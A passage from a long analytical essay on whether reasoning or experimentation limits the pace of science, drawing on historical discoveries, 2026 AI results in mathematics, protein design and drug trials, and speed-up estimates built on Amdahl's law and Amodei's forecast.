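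Mixing samples can save even more work. Suppose a laboratory can detect a protective chemical that only one of the 1,024 varieties makes. The foresters prepare ten mixtures, each with sap from half of the varieties, so that each variety goes into a different combination of mixtures. The pattern of positive results then identifies the variety after ten tests instead of up to 1,024.

The satellite example is weaker than it looks, because the engineers tested the prediction before relying on it. In 1977 they launched a trial satellite with Einstein's correction switched off and timed its clock for about three weeks. The clock ran fast by very nearly the predicted amount, and they then switched the correction on.

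A better argument in the supplement is that people already think more and experiment less when experiments are expensive. Software engineers run half-finished programs all day to see what breaks, because a failure costs almost nothing. The builders of a space probe spend a long time getting the design right and pack in as many instruments as they can. So the number of experiments in a field depends partly on what they cost. But probe designers can rely on reasoning because they already know the laws of mechanics, while the foresters don't know how the fungus works.

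Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, uses a simple model to put a ceiling on the gain from better choices. A researcher recognises the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks one at random. If a share *r* of all hypotheses are good, the chance of testing a good one is

β + (1 − β) × r

If β is 0.1 for a human and 0.9 for a superintelligence, and one hypothesis in ten is good, the human tests a good one 19 percent of the time and the superintelligence 91 percent. The superintelligence therefore progresses 4.8 times as fast. As good hypotheses become rarer, this advantage approaches nine, the ratio of the two βs. A test takes equally long for both, so slow tests also limit how fast either can progress. In simulations with slow physical tests, even a researcher who always chose correctly needed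 902 units of time, compared with about nine when tests were a hundred times faster.

The ceiling of nine follows from the values chosen for β. If human scientists recognised the best hypothesis only one time in a thousand, the ceiling would be 900. The model also fixes how long a test takes and runs tests one after another, so it leaves out the sap test, the leaves and the mixtures. It measures the benefit of choosing hypotheses better, which is only one of the ways reasoning saves experiments.

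### The eclipse and the genome

According to the supplement, physicists didn't need to wait for the 1919 eclipse test of Einstein's theory of general relativity, in which British astronomers photographed stars near the darkened Sun. The theory already explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, but physicists gave this little credit because the data were older than the theory. This is another case in which scientific norms led physicists to discard evidence.

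Suppose a wrong theory could have given any figure for Mercury from 0 to 100 seconds of arc with equal probability. It would have a 2 percent chance of landing within one second of 43, so the match provides between five and six bits of evidence. Einstein had already tried another theory on the same figure, which removes about one bit. This is still good evidence, especially since the theory had nothing he could adjust to improve the fit. But it is far less than the 27 bits in Yudkowsky's example, so most of the case for the theory had to come from the principles behind it.

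The supplement puts the wait for the eclipse test at eight years, but only three and a half years passed between November 1915 and May 1919. The wait was eight years if counted from 1911, when Einstein first published a figure for the bending of starlight. That figure was half the correct one, so a successful test in the first half of those eight years would have caught a mistake he had not noticed. The supplement also says the 1919 photographs agreed precisely with the theory, whereas *Einstein's Speed* calls the measurement too imprecise to be reliable and its result largely luck. If so, physicists who waited for the eclipse learned less from it than they thought, and the supplement's conclusion about the wait is stronger than its own account suggests.

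Its suggestions for faster tests are less persuasive. Clocks on satellites could have tested the theory within a day, but nobody in 1915 could launch a satellite.

The other main example is the Human Genome Project, which worked out the order of the chemical letters in human DNA. According to the supplement, planners expected it to take fifteen years and $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the final two years with better methods and equipment. The overall time saved was modest, but the speedup near the end was much larger. If half of the work took eleven years and the other half took two, the later methods were more than five times as fast.

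This is good evidence that researchers can ease a bottleneck while working through it. But they did so by improving the measurement, not by replacing it with reasoning. Nobody could have deduced the sequence from what biologists knew in 1990, so laboratory machines had to read it.

### Discoveries made more than once

The dates of discoveries are another way to tell whether a lack of thought or a lack of evidence delayed them. If evidence was missing, several people should make the same discovery soon after it becomes available. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Sunspots are a clear case, because earlier astronomers had the intelligence to discover them but lacked the instrument. The telescope appeared in 1608, and within about three years Galileo and at least three other people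 had observed sunspots through one.

Calculus is also on the list of multiple discoveries, because Newton and Leibniz developed it separately about ten years apart. Both men built on several decades of other people's mathematics, and neither needed a new measurement. Multiple discoveries therefore show that earlier knowledge matters, but this knowledge can come from thinking as well as experiments.

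Luuk overlooks this in an argument about Archimedes, who was probably as able as Einstein but could not have discovered relativity. Archimedes lacked algebraic notation, calculus, good records of the planets' movements and the Michelson–Morley experiment, which failed to detect the Earth's motion through space. The records and the experiment required instruments and patience, but algebra and calculus required only thought. If only thinking separated Archimedes from Newton, a mind a thousand times as fast would have made those 1,900 years of progress in about two years.

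General relativity nearly became a multiple discovery as well. Quanta Magazine reports that the mathematician David Hilbert was close to his own version in late 1915. But Hilbert had heard Einstein lecture on the subject that summer, so they were not working independently.

Lists of multiples also leave out every discovery that nobody made. Suppose 100 discoveries are within reach in a certain decade, and the number of people who make each one is random, with an average of one. About 37 will then have no discoverer, 37 will have one and 26 will have two or more. A historian would count 63 discoveries, see that four in ten were multiples, and might conclude that they were bound to be made then, even though the 37 that everyone missed were equally within reach.

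### Ideas that waited

Some ideas were available long before anyone used them. Gregor Mendel, a monk in Brno, published his experiments on heredity in peas in 1866. They showed that traits pass from parents to offspring as separate units, in regular ratios. Hardly anyone took notice until 1900, 34 years later, when three botanists reported similar results. Peas grow in a single season, so anyone who took the paper seriously could have repeated the main experiments in about three years.

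Mendel's contemporaries had some excuse for overlooking his work. He didn't find the same ratios when he tried hawkweed, and in 1866 nobody had described how chromosomes behave when cells divide, which later explained how the hereditary units he proposed could be passed on. Mendel's laws also count as a multiple discovery, because the botanists who rediscovered them in 1900 had worked separately. The same history can therefore support either side of the argument, depending on whether the discovery is dated to 1866 or 1900.

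Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, deliberately looked for neglected connections. In 1986 he noticed that some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less thick, while others linked thick blood to Raynaud's syndrome, in which fingers turn cold and white. The two groups of papers almost never cited each other. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later found some benefit. This is a real case like the foresters' soil survey and planting register. Swanson got the idea from reading, but doctors still needed the trial to find out whether fish oil helped patients.

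Neglected ideas are even more selective evidence than multiples. People remember Mendel because he was right, and nobody keeps a list of the neglected papers of 1866 that were wrong. If a hundred papers had looked equally promising and each took three years to check, finding Mendel's would have taken about 150 years of experiments on average. A reader who could tell which paper was right could have avoided nearly all of that work. But we chose this example with hindsight, so it can't show that anyone at the time could have identified the right paper.

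### Giving a machine only the old evidence

A fairer test would give a good reasoner only what people knew before a discovery and see whether it could make the discovery. Historians can't do this, because they already know the answer, but AI developers can try. Hassabis has proposed training a model on nothing later than 1911 and seeing whether it can come up with general relativity. *The Einstein Test* describes a version in which developers would submit their system before a committee of experts chose the breakthrough.

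Early attempts have mostly failed, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), which summarises a report in *Nature*. One developer trained a model on text from before 1900 and described to it how light can knock electrons out of metal. The model suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the modern idea of light quanta, but it seldom got that far with other problems. Another model, Talkie, was meant to learn only from text up to 1930, yet it sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly. Old documents are often misdated, and a few later ones in the training data are enough to spoil the test. Talkie is also small by current standards, with 13 billion adjustable values, and *Introducing talkie* says larger models are needed to see how ability grows with size. Its failures are therefore weak evidence about the best current systems.

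In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects that making language models larger won't be enough. Zahavy argues that Einstein had too little data for anyone to reach general relativity by generalising from examples, so somebody had to invent the premises. Zahavy, too, thinks language models are missing a kind of thought, because they can work out the consequences of premises but can't invent them.

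An experiment by the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues separates thought from evidence more cleanly than the historical models do. As 张 reports, they gave an AI model the orbits of planets in many simulated solar systems that obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something from the orbits, but it produced a different, wrong law for each system. Newton found the law from the orbits of a single system, with the help of Kepler's work, so the model probably didn't need more orbits.

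## What AI results of 2025 and 2026 show

Open problems test a model more fairly than old discoveries, whose answers may have leaked into its training data. In 2026 AI systems solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. They also designed experiments and proteins, and a drug found with AI entered the last stage of clinical trials. These results form a natural experiment because the fields differ in how much they depend on work in the physical world. If thinking limits research, AI should speed up mathematics far more than medicine.

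The fields also differ in how soon researchers find out they are wrong. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, point out that a proof checker accepts a mathematical result or reports the error within seconds. Calculating whether a new material would be stable takes hours and gives only a rough answer, and trying to make it can take months.

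### Hundreds of theorems in six weeks

OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026. By 21 September the model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. It had also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for flowing liquids can break down. On 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

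*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the release solves the whole problem in 63 percent of the 372 groups and special cases in another 27 percent. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14. Only 21 percent of the results are counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by trying many cases. Most of the others are general proofs.

Most of the results also needed little computing. They came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert this to between 1 and 20 million tokens (fragments of words) per result, at a cost of $100 to $1,000. A person reading 238 words a minute would need between 50 and 1,000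 hours just to read them, so three hours of the model's thinking could correspond to half a year of a mathematician's work.

The best-known results of 2026 took more work, and some came from other teams.

| Problem | Open since | Solved | By |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | 1946 | May 2026 | An internal OpenAI model |
| Navier–Stokes problem | A prize problem since 2000 | September 2026 | As many as 10,000 OpenAI agents |
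| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | November 2026 | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with the AI model Claude |
| VP ≠ VNP | Late 1970s | November 2026 | Models from Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Exponent of matrix multiplication | 1969 | October and November 2026 | An OpenAI model |

The Riemann hypothesis is about how regularly prime numbers are spread. A formula predicts how many primes lie below a number x, and the hypothesis implies that the prediction is off by at most roughly √x. In October, OpenAI released a proof of a weaker limit, roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10^16, that limit is about 10^14, while the full hypothesis gives about 10^8. Alpöge released the full proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after volunteers confirmed that the code compiles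 and proves the correct statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

VP ≠ VNP concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. If the table has a and b in its top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 20 rows, each is a sum of about 2.4 × 10^18 products. The determinant's minus signs allow a shortcut of a few thousand steps. The theorem is that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using addition and multiplication. Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs on 23 November, both with versions for Lean. Such a proof has to rule out every possible shortcut, including those nobody has thought of, so a computer can't find one just by testing candidate shortcuts.

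Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the school method takes about n³ steps. Decades of human work lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it could eventually reach 2. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, among the October results. In November OpenAI's model proved that no method can do better, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). For matrices with 10,000 rows, ignoring constant factors, the school method takes 10^12 steps, the best human method 3 × 10^9, and the new one 10^9. We rarely know how close people had come to the best possible answer, but here they had lowered the exponent by 0.63 out of a possible 0.75, or 84 percent of the way.

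Another burst of results concerns networks. The degree–diameter problem is to find the largest number of points a network can have if each point has a limited number of links and any point can reach any other in a limited number of steps. With three links per point and two steps, a point reaches three neighbours, and each of those reaches two more. The limit is therefore 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 points, and a network of that size exists. For most larger cases nobody knows the limit, so enthusiasts keep a table of the largest networks found. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, counts 192 new records between January and 7 October 2026, in 80 of the table's 126 entries. Data on older records are incomplete, and DeBardeleben cautions that the timing doesn't prove AI caused the burst. A network with one extra point also counts as a new record. But the problem suits AI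 well, because a computer can both propose a network and check it.

### Was human thought the constraint?

Mathematicians never have to wait for a measurement. Every provable theorem already follows from the axioms, so an ideal reasoner would have proved it long ago by thinking alone. The surprise is how little thinking many of these problems needed. If a problem stays open for decades and a model then solves it in three hours, a missing instrument or slow approval can't explain the delay. Good ideas hadn't run out either, though the remaining ones may have been very hard for people to find.

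The choice of problems weakens this inference. The model produced results on about 9 percent of the 4,000 problems and full solutions to about 6 percent. If the failures took as long as the successes, OpenAI used about 32 hours of computing per success instead of three. An earlier OpenAI announcement reported a success rate of 45 percent, so the rate seems to depend heavily on which problems the company picks and how much computing the model uses on them. Some old problems also remained unsolved only because few people tried them. Quanta Magazine notes that AI's greatest mathematical successes have come on questions from Paul Erdős, who posed thousands.

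Neglect can't be the whole explanation, though. Leech and colleagues count 90 successes among the 500 open problems that AI models ranked as most important. Even if OpenAI posed all 500 to the model, its success rate on them was 18 percent, twice the rate for the whole set. The model apparently did better on important problems than on the rest.

The amount of computing used also makes these results harder to interpret. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes. According to TechSpot, 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours. That is up to 880,000 hours, or 440 years of full-time work, before allowing for how much faster an agent reads and writes. A few hundred mathematicians could have done 440 years of work in about two years, but they could not have exchanged every partial result as they went. The Navier–Stokes solution may therefore be as much evidence of slow communication between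 people as of the limits of one mind. Sheer quantity of thought can't explain the ten results that OpenAI had released in August, because finding all of them took about $2,000 worth of tokens, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

All of these systems also built on human work. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting August results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The October result on primes works by making two existing methods compatible. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. A model in 1859 could not have found the same proof, however fast it was. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) appears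 with a census of the published results behind the proof, compiled by Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo. The date of the latest result the proof needs would show how long it had been within reach. If that result came out in 2015, the proof had been within reach for eleven years, rather than for all 167 years since Riemann posed the hypothesis.

The results depend on earlier work, but they still count against the view that thinking was never the constraint. The necessary ideas were already published, and someone had to combine them, as with the foresters' soil survey and planting register. No mathematician has time to learn most of 50 years of number theory in depth, but a model can. The results therefore fit the burden of knowledge especially well. They are weaker evidence that models reason better than people from the same knowledge, because nobody limited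 the models to what one specialist knows.

The Riemann proof is not a test of AI working alone, either, because Alpöge spent months on it. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he first directed the search in an easier setting and then moved it to one that might let him combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. We can't tell how long either would have needed without the other. VP ≠ VNP is a better test, since AI wrote both proofs. Two proofs of a problem from the 1970s on the same day look like a multiple discovery, made possible by strong enough models as the discovery of sunspots was by the telescope. But rival companies time their announcements to match each other, so the proofs may have been found further apart than they were announced.

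### Solved but not yet understood

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, objected to the race to solve major problems with AI. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and the other signatories accept that AI can now solve such problems, but argue that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. When a person proves a famous conjecture, the proof usually brings new ideas that others can learn, so counting solved problems was a fair way to measure progress. AI can solve a problem without adding to understanding in this way.

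The Riemann proof, which came two months later, illustrates the worry. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* that Alpöge's attempt at a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". At two minutes a page, reading it would take about four years of full-time work. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks the proof's 17 million lines of Lean probably exceed all the Lean code humans have written.

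Human understanding may still catch up quickly. By 22 November Rubinstein had used three AI systems to draft a 265-page guide to the proof, though it leaves thirteen necessary steps unproved. After OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May, human mathematicians substantially improved on its result within weeks, and they could hardly have done so without understanding it. AI also helps people read each other's work. On the day Alpöge announced his proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft in which a human author tried to prove the same hypothesis. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

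How much the medallists' objection matters for the pace of discovery depends on who makes the next discovery. Four other papers in the October release already cite the release's result on primes, so a model can build on a theorem before people have absorbed it. But people still choose most of the problems, and they will choose badly if they don't know why earlier problems turned out as they did. Producing unexplained theorems faster is also only partly progress for anyone who does mathematics to understand it.

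### Experiments that run on computers

In AI research, experiments are computer programs. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well people and models choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The person or model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, and the same coding agent ran them for everyone, so programming skill made no difference. Compared with the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 experts, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, meaning that it needed about 43 percent as much computing for its experiments.

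This is some of the most direct evidence that better thinking can replace experiments. The comparison is also demanding, because the best of many attempts will reflect some luck as well as skill. If the same advantage carried over to forestry, a team that now needs four rounds of planting for each success would need fewer than two and wait just under nine years instead of twenty. It may not carry over, since AI developers know AI research better than any other subject and have strong reasons to train their models for it. Models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, which implies that ten months before this result they were only about a quarter as efficient as the best experts.

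Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, got much less impressive results when it tested six recent models on tasks its staff had done, grading the answers by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that on every task, all six models fell short of the standard Epoch expects of employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own answers to better ones by humans.

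TasteVal measures how much computing a researcher needs to get a result, while Epoch asked whether the finished work was good enough to use. A model could choose its experiments well and still write a report that misses the point. The model's preference for its own work is the more serious weakness, because a researcher who can't recognise a better answer won't improve by working longer. In mathematics, a model can use Lean to check its proofs instead of relying on its own judgment.

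OpenAI's figures on its own research also don't show whether it is making more discoveries. DeBardeleben reports that by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agents' work for every day of human work, and that each person running experiments was running a record number. More computing power may explain part of that, and more experiments don't necessarily mean more discoveries.

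### Proteins, materials and patients

In November 2026 OpenAI showed that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design proteins, a job that usually needs specialised biology models. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes laboratory tests against five targets, the molecules that a useful protein should bind to. Specialised models helped supply the sequences and choose candidates. UA.News reported in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* that about 11 percent of the designs bound to their targets.

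An 89 percent failure rate adds little delay if a laboratory can test many designs at once. If each design had an independent 11 percent chance of working, testing 20 together would give a 90 percent chance that at least one works. Somebody still had to make and test the proteins, because the models could not predict which ones would work. Sticking to a target is also only the first requirement for a drug.

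Making the candidates is often the slow part of finding new materials. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues note in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) that computers can now predict millions of new crystal structures, but laboratories must still make the crystals to confirm them. Robots help with this work in the "self-driving" laboratories that Jedlička describes in *Quo Vadis?* (2026), where AI systems choose experiments and robotic equipment carries them out. DeBardeleben expects these laboratories to work best where researchers can standardise samples and instruments, and to help less with large facilities or observations that nobody can repeat.

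Some new experiments would be unnecessary if records of earlier ones were available. Journals rarely publish failures, so a model trained on papers has little data on the recipes chemists have already tried and abandoned. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which a model trained on unpublished failures from lab notebooks was better than experienced chemists at predicting how to make a family of crystals. Sharing such notebooks might save more time than a more capable model would.

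AI can save less time in clinical trials. On 9 September 2026 the company Insilico Medicine gave the first patient in a Phase 3 trial a dose of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it had found with AI. *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026) calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. The trial needs willing patients, and however much anyone thinks about the molecule, doctors have to wait to see whether the patients' lungs get worse.

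A better drug could still make a trial smaller. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. But Tomašev and colleagues warn that if AI produces treatments tailored to small groups of patients, each trial will have fewer people to recruit from. A new drug must also beat the existing ones, which keep improving.

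### Physical access or a clear answer?

So far, AI's progress across fields is much as expected from the natural experiment, with mathematics far ahead and medicine behind. But unlike medicine, mathematics needs no laboratory, and a computer can check its answers. Sorting the results by both differences helps to separate their effects.

| | A quick, clear check | No quick, clear check |
|---|---|---|
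| **Needs only computers** | Hundreds of open problems solved in 2026 | Epoch's research tasks, where no model met the standard |
| **Needs the physical world** | Protein binding, where about 11% of designs worked | Rentosertib, which is three to four years from approval |

Models do worse on Epoch's tasks than on theorems, and physical access alone can't explain the gap, so a clear check on the answer also seems to matter. One likely reason is that developers can automatically reward a model in training whenever a computer confirms its answer. If so, the results support the discouraging reading of environmental fit, in which an AI system becomes good at the kind of problem its makers could grade. TasteVal suggests that the weakness on other problems may not last, because within a year models overtook the best experts at choosing experiments.

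The comparison is also weak because companies have spent far more effort on famous theorems than on, say, tree diseases. Nobody has set 10,000 agents to work on a fungus for 88 hours. Results also take longer to appear in medicine than in mathematics. A theorem that a model proved in October was public the same month, but a drug that the same model designed in October could hardly reach patients before 2030. Rentosertib had to pass earlier trials, so it must come from much older AI systems than the one that solved Navier–Stokes. We would therefore expect no medical breakthroughs yet from the models of 2026, even if they are good at medicine.

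### More papers on fewer topics

If AI works best where data are plentiful and answers are easy to check, scientists who use it may move towards subjects like these. A study in *Nature* in early 2026 found signs of this in 41.3 million papers from the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as others and received 4.84 times as many citations, as Bisht and colleagues report. But as scientists adopted AI, the range of topics they studied shrank by 4.63 percent and their engagement with one another's work fell by 22 percent.

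The figures don't show that AI triples a scientist's output, because people who take up new tools early may already have been more productive or had larger laboratories. The extra papers each received about 1.6 times as many citations as other papers, so the figures don't suggest that they are worthless, though fashionable methods attract citations too. The study doesn't cover the models of late 2026, which can do much more of the research work than earlier tools could.

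*AI won't fix a broken system* (Requarth, 2026) argues from these results that AI helps scientists succeed in a reward system that already favoured safe projects, and so could narrow science as a whole. A fall of less than 5 percent in the range of topics is small compared with a threefold rise in papers, and a field may gain from concentrating on problems that have become easier. But it would lose if the neglected questions were the important ones. For example, a forester with AI might spend years on the thousands of leaf photographs already online and never plant the trees that would show how the fungus kills.

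Using models from several companies may not widen the range of hypotheses much. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models from four providers for hypotheses in two natural sciences and found that the models' answers resembled one another. A laboratory that wants an unusual hypothesis may have to train a model on different data, such as its own failed experiments.

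## Estimates of how much faster AI could make science

How much AI speeds up a field depends partly on how researchers in that field spend their time. With a few assumptions, we can use each explanation for slow science to make a numerical estimate of the speedup.

### Amdahl's law

The usual starting point is a formula that the computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967. Suppose thinking takes up a share f of a project's time, and AI makes the thinking s times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. Then

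speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If thinking takes 90 percent of a project's time and becomes instantaneous, only the other 10 percent remains, so the project goes ten times as fast. If thinking takes 50 percent, the project goes twice as fast.

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 100 times as fast | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
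| 20% | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The foresters belong in the 20 percent row because they spend one year in five choosing a candidate. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) uses the same share in a chip design example, where producing candidate designs 20 times as fast makes the whole job only 1.235 times as fast.

Once thinking is fast, speeding it up further barely helps. If AI does 90 percent of the work, going from 100 times as fast to instantaneous raises the overall speed-up only from 9.2 to 10. Raising AI's share of the work to 99 percent helps much more, giving a speed-up of 50 even if the thinking is only 100 times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a similar distinction in its model of AI research. More efficient AI does more thinking with the same computing power, while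 more capable AI reduces the share of tasks that only people can do.

The four explanations affect different parts of the calculation. Cognitive limits affect s, because a mind without them could think much faster. External bottlenecks make up 1 − f, the fraction that AI does not speed up. If human minds fit science poorly, a better-suited mind would also choose better experiments and need fewer of them. The increasing difficulty of search determines how long a speed-up lasts, because each discovery takes more work than the one before.

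### Which numbers to use

Estimates of the share of scientific work that AI could speed up vary widely. Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that AI could take over 90 percent of what holds mathematics back, but only 30 percent in commercial aviation, where companies have to build prototypes, satisfy regulators and replace whole fleets. Progress could then be at most 10 times as fast in mathematics and 1.4 times as fast in aviation. Blekhman gives an example from biomedicine in which reading and forming hypotheses take 5 percent of a project's time, so doing them 100 times as fast saves less than 5 percent. But Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, surveyed eight senior biomedical researchers and found that "cognitive" tasks took 73 percent of their projects' time. If AI did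 those tasks instantly, a project would go 3.7 times as fast.

Much of the gap between 5 and 73 percent comes from differences in what people count as thinking. Hebenstreit and colleagues count everything except carrying out the experiments, including ethics approval and publication. Much of that time is spent waiting. They cite one study in which peer review took 17 weeks, although other research suggests a reviewer spends about six hours on each round. An AI system that read the paper in a minute would save those six hours, but would save the 17 weeks only if journals let it replace the reviewers. The share that AI can speed up therefore depends partly on what institutions allow.

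Amdahl's law also assumes that the rest of the project stays the same. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) argues that a fixed split between the two parts is no longer realistic even for computers. In science, better reasoning can reduce the number of experiments. If a project needs only one experiment for every k it needed before, the formula becomes

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) / k + f / s)

For example, if the foresters' choices were instant and always right, k would be 4 and the speed-up would be 5, as before. Duraisamy accepts that the shares could change in this way once AI is good enough. A forecaster who uses today's shares implicitly assumes that k is 1.

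The third dispute is about how much work can happen at the same time. Amdahl's law gives the time for one project, but a field can run many at once. With 100 teams instead of four, the foresters would find 25 times as many resistant varieties a year, although each team would still take twenty years per success. This works only if the teams don't depend on each other's results or duplicate each other's work.

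Faster thinking can also be less useful when steps overlap. If foresters already chose their next candidate while the current seedlings were growing, choosing would add nothing to the total time, so an AI system that chose instantly would not save any.

### A century of biology in a decade

The best-known forecast is in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He predicts that AI could bring the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years of "powerful AI" being developed. He defines powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed, and they could direct laboratory work as well as analyse data.

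Amodei bases his tenfold figure on the rate of major discoveries, not on Amdahl's law. He thinks a small number of discoveries, roughly one a year, account for more than half of the progress in biology. Most are new ways to measure or alter living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, for three reasons. A few people make many of them, which suggests they depend more on skill than luck. Small projects with little support often succeed. And many discoveries could have come earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes in general.

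These are reasonable arguments that better thinking would help, but they don't show that it would speed up discovery tenfold. The people who make several discoveries may also have the best laboratories, and CRISPR is an example chosen with hindsight, like Mendel's peas. Even if major discoveries came ten times as often, progress as a whole might not be ten times as fast. If they account for half of progress and the other half continues at its old pace, the total is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1, or 5.5 times as fast. Amodei avoids this by assuming that most other progress follows from the major discoveries.

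Amodei doesn't predict a hundredfold speed-up, because some experiments have to follow one another, and cells and animals grow at their own pace. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one, even though the first rate is at least as fast. These views are consistent if experiments impose a fixed delay but many can run at once. For example, a million teams of foresters would have no resistant trees after one year, but a great many after five.

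The most obvious objection to the forecast is that clinical trials are slow. Amodei answers that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. Regulators approved the first mRNA COVID vaccines in about nine months, and he thinks a very good drug could take about a year in all. But those vaccine trials were quick partly because infections were common, so researchers soon saw who fell ill. To be tested that quickly, a drug that prevents a disease over twenty years would need an earlier sign that it works, as Amodei says of drugs for ageing.

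### Separate figures for thinking and laboratory work

Hebenstreit and colleagues collected 20 reported speed-ups from 16 publications and used them to describe two levels of AI. At the lower level, which they think current systems can reach, both thinking and laboratory work go twice as fast. At the higher level, thinking goes 100 times as fast and laboratory work 25 times. They applied these figures to a hypothetical 36-month project with 24 months of thinking and 12 months of laboratory work, including three months for biological processes that can't be sped up.

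| | Laboratory work as now | Laboratory work 2 times as fast | Laboratory work 25 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Thinking as now** | 36 months | 31.5 months | 27.4 months |
| **Thinking 2 times as fast** | 24 months | 19.5 months | 15.4 months |
| **Thinking 100 times as fast** | 12.2 months | 7.7 months | 3.6 months |

If only the thinking speeds up, the project goes three times as fast. In the best case, it goes ten times as fast, and the three months of biology make up 83 percent of the remaining time, so even infinitely fast thinking and robots could not raise the speed-up above 12.

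The reported speed-ups are weaker evidence than the table suggests, because some measure how much work a laboratory completes rather than how soon a result arrives. An automated chemistry system did 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times the manual rate. It ran day and night, 16 samples at a time, and each batch took about four and a half hours. That helps a chemist who needs hundreds of results, but not one who needs each result before choosing the next experiment. A protein-engineering project that would normally have taken 6 to 12 months took six months, partly because of shipping delays.

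The eight researchers in the survey were sceptical about the higher level. All seven who answered the question about designing experiments thought a hundredfold speed-up was too high, and seven of eight thought the same for generating hypotheses. Seven of eight also thought 25 times was too high for carrying out experiments. They found large speed-ups more plausible for preparing manuscripts and for ethics approval. All eight expected the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools to be at least a moderate limit. The sample is very small. The researchers also answered before the results of 2026, so their doubts about hypotheses now carry less weight than their doubts about experiments, where they know from experience how long steps such as collecting blood from 200 people take.

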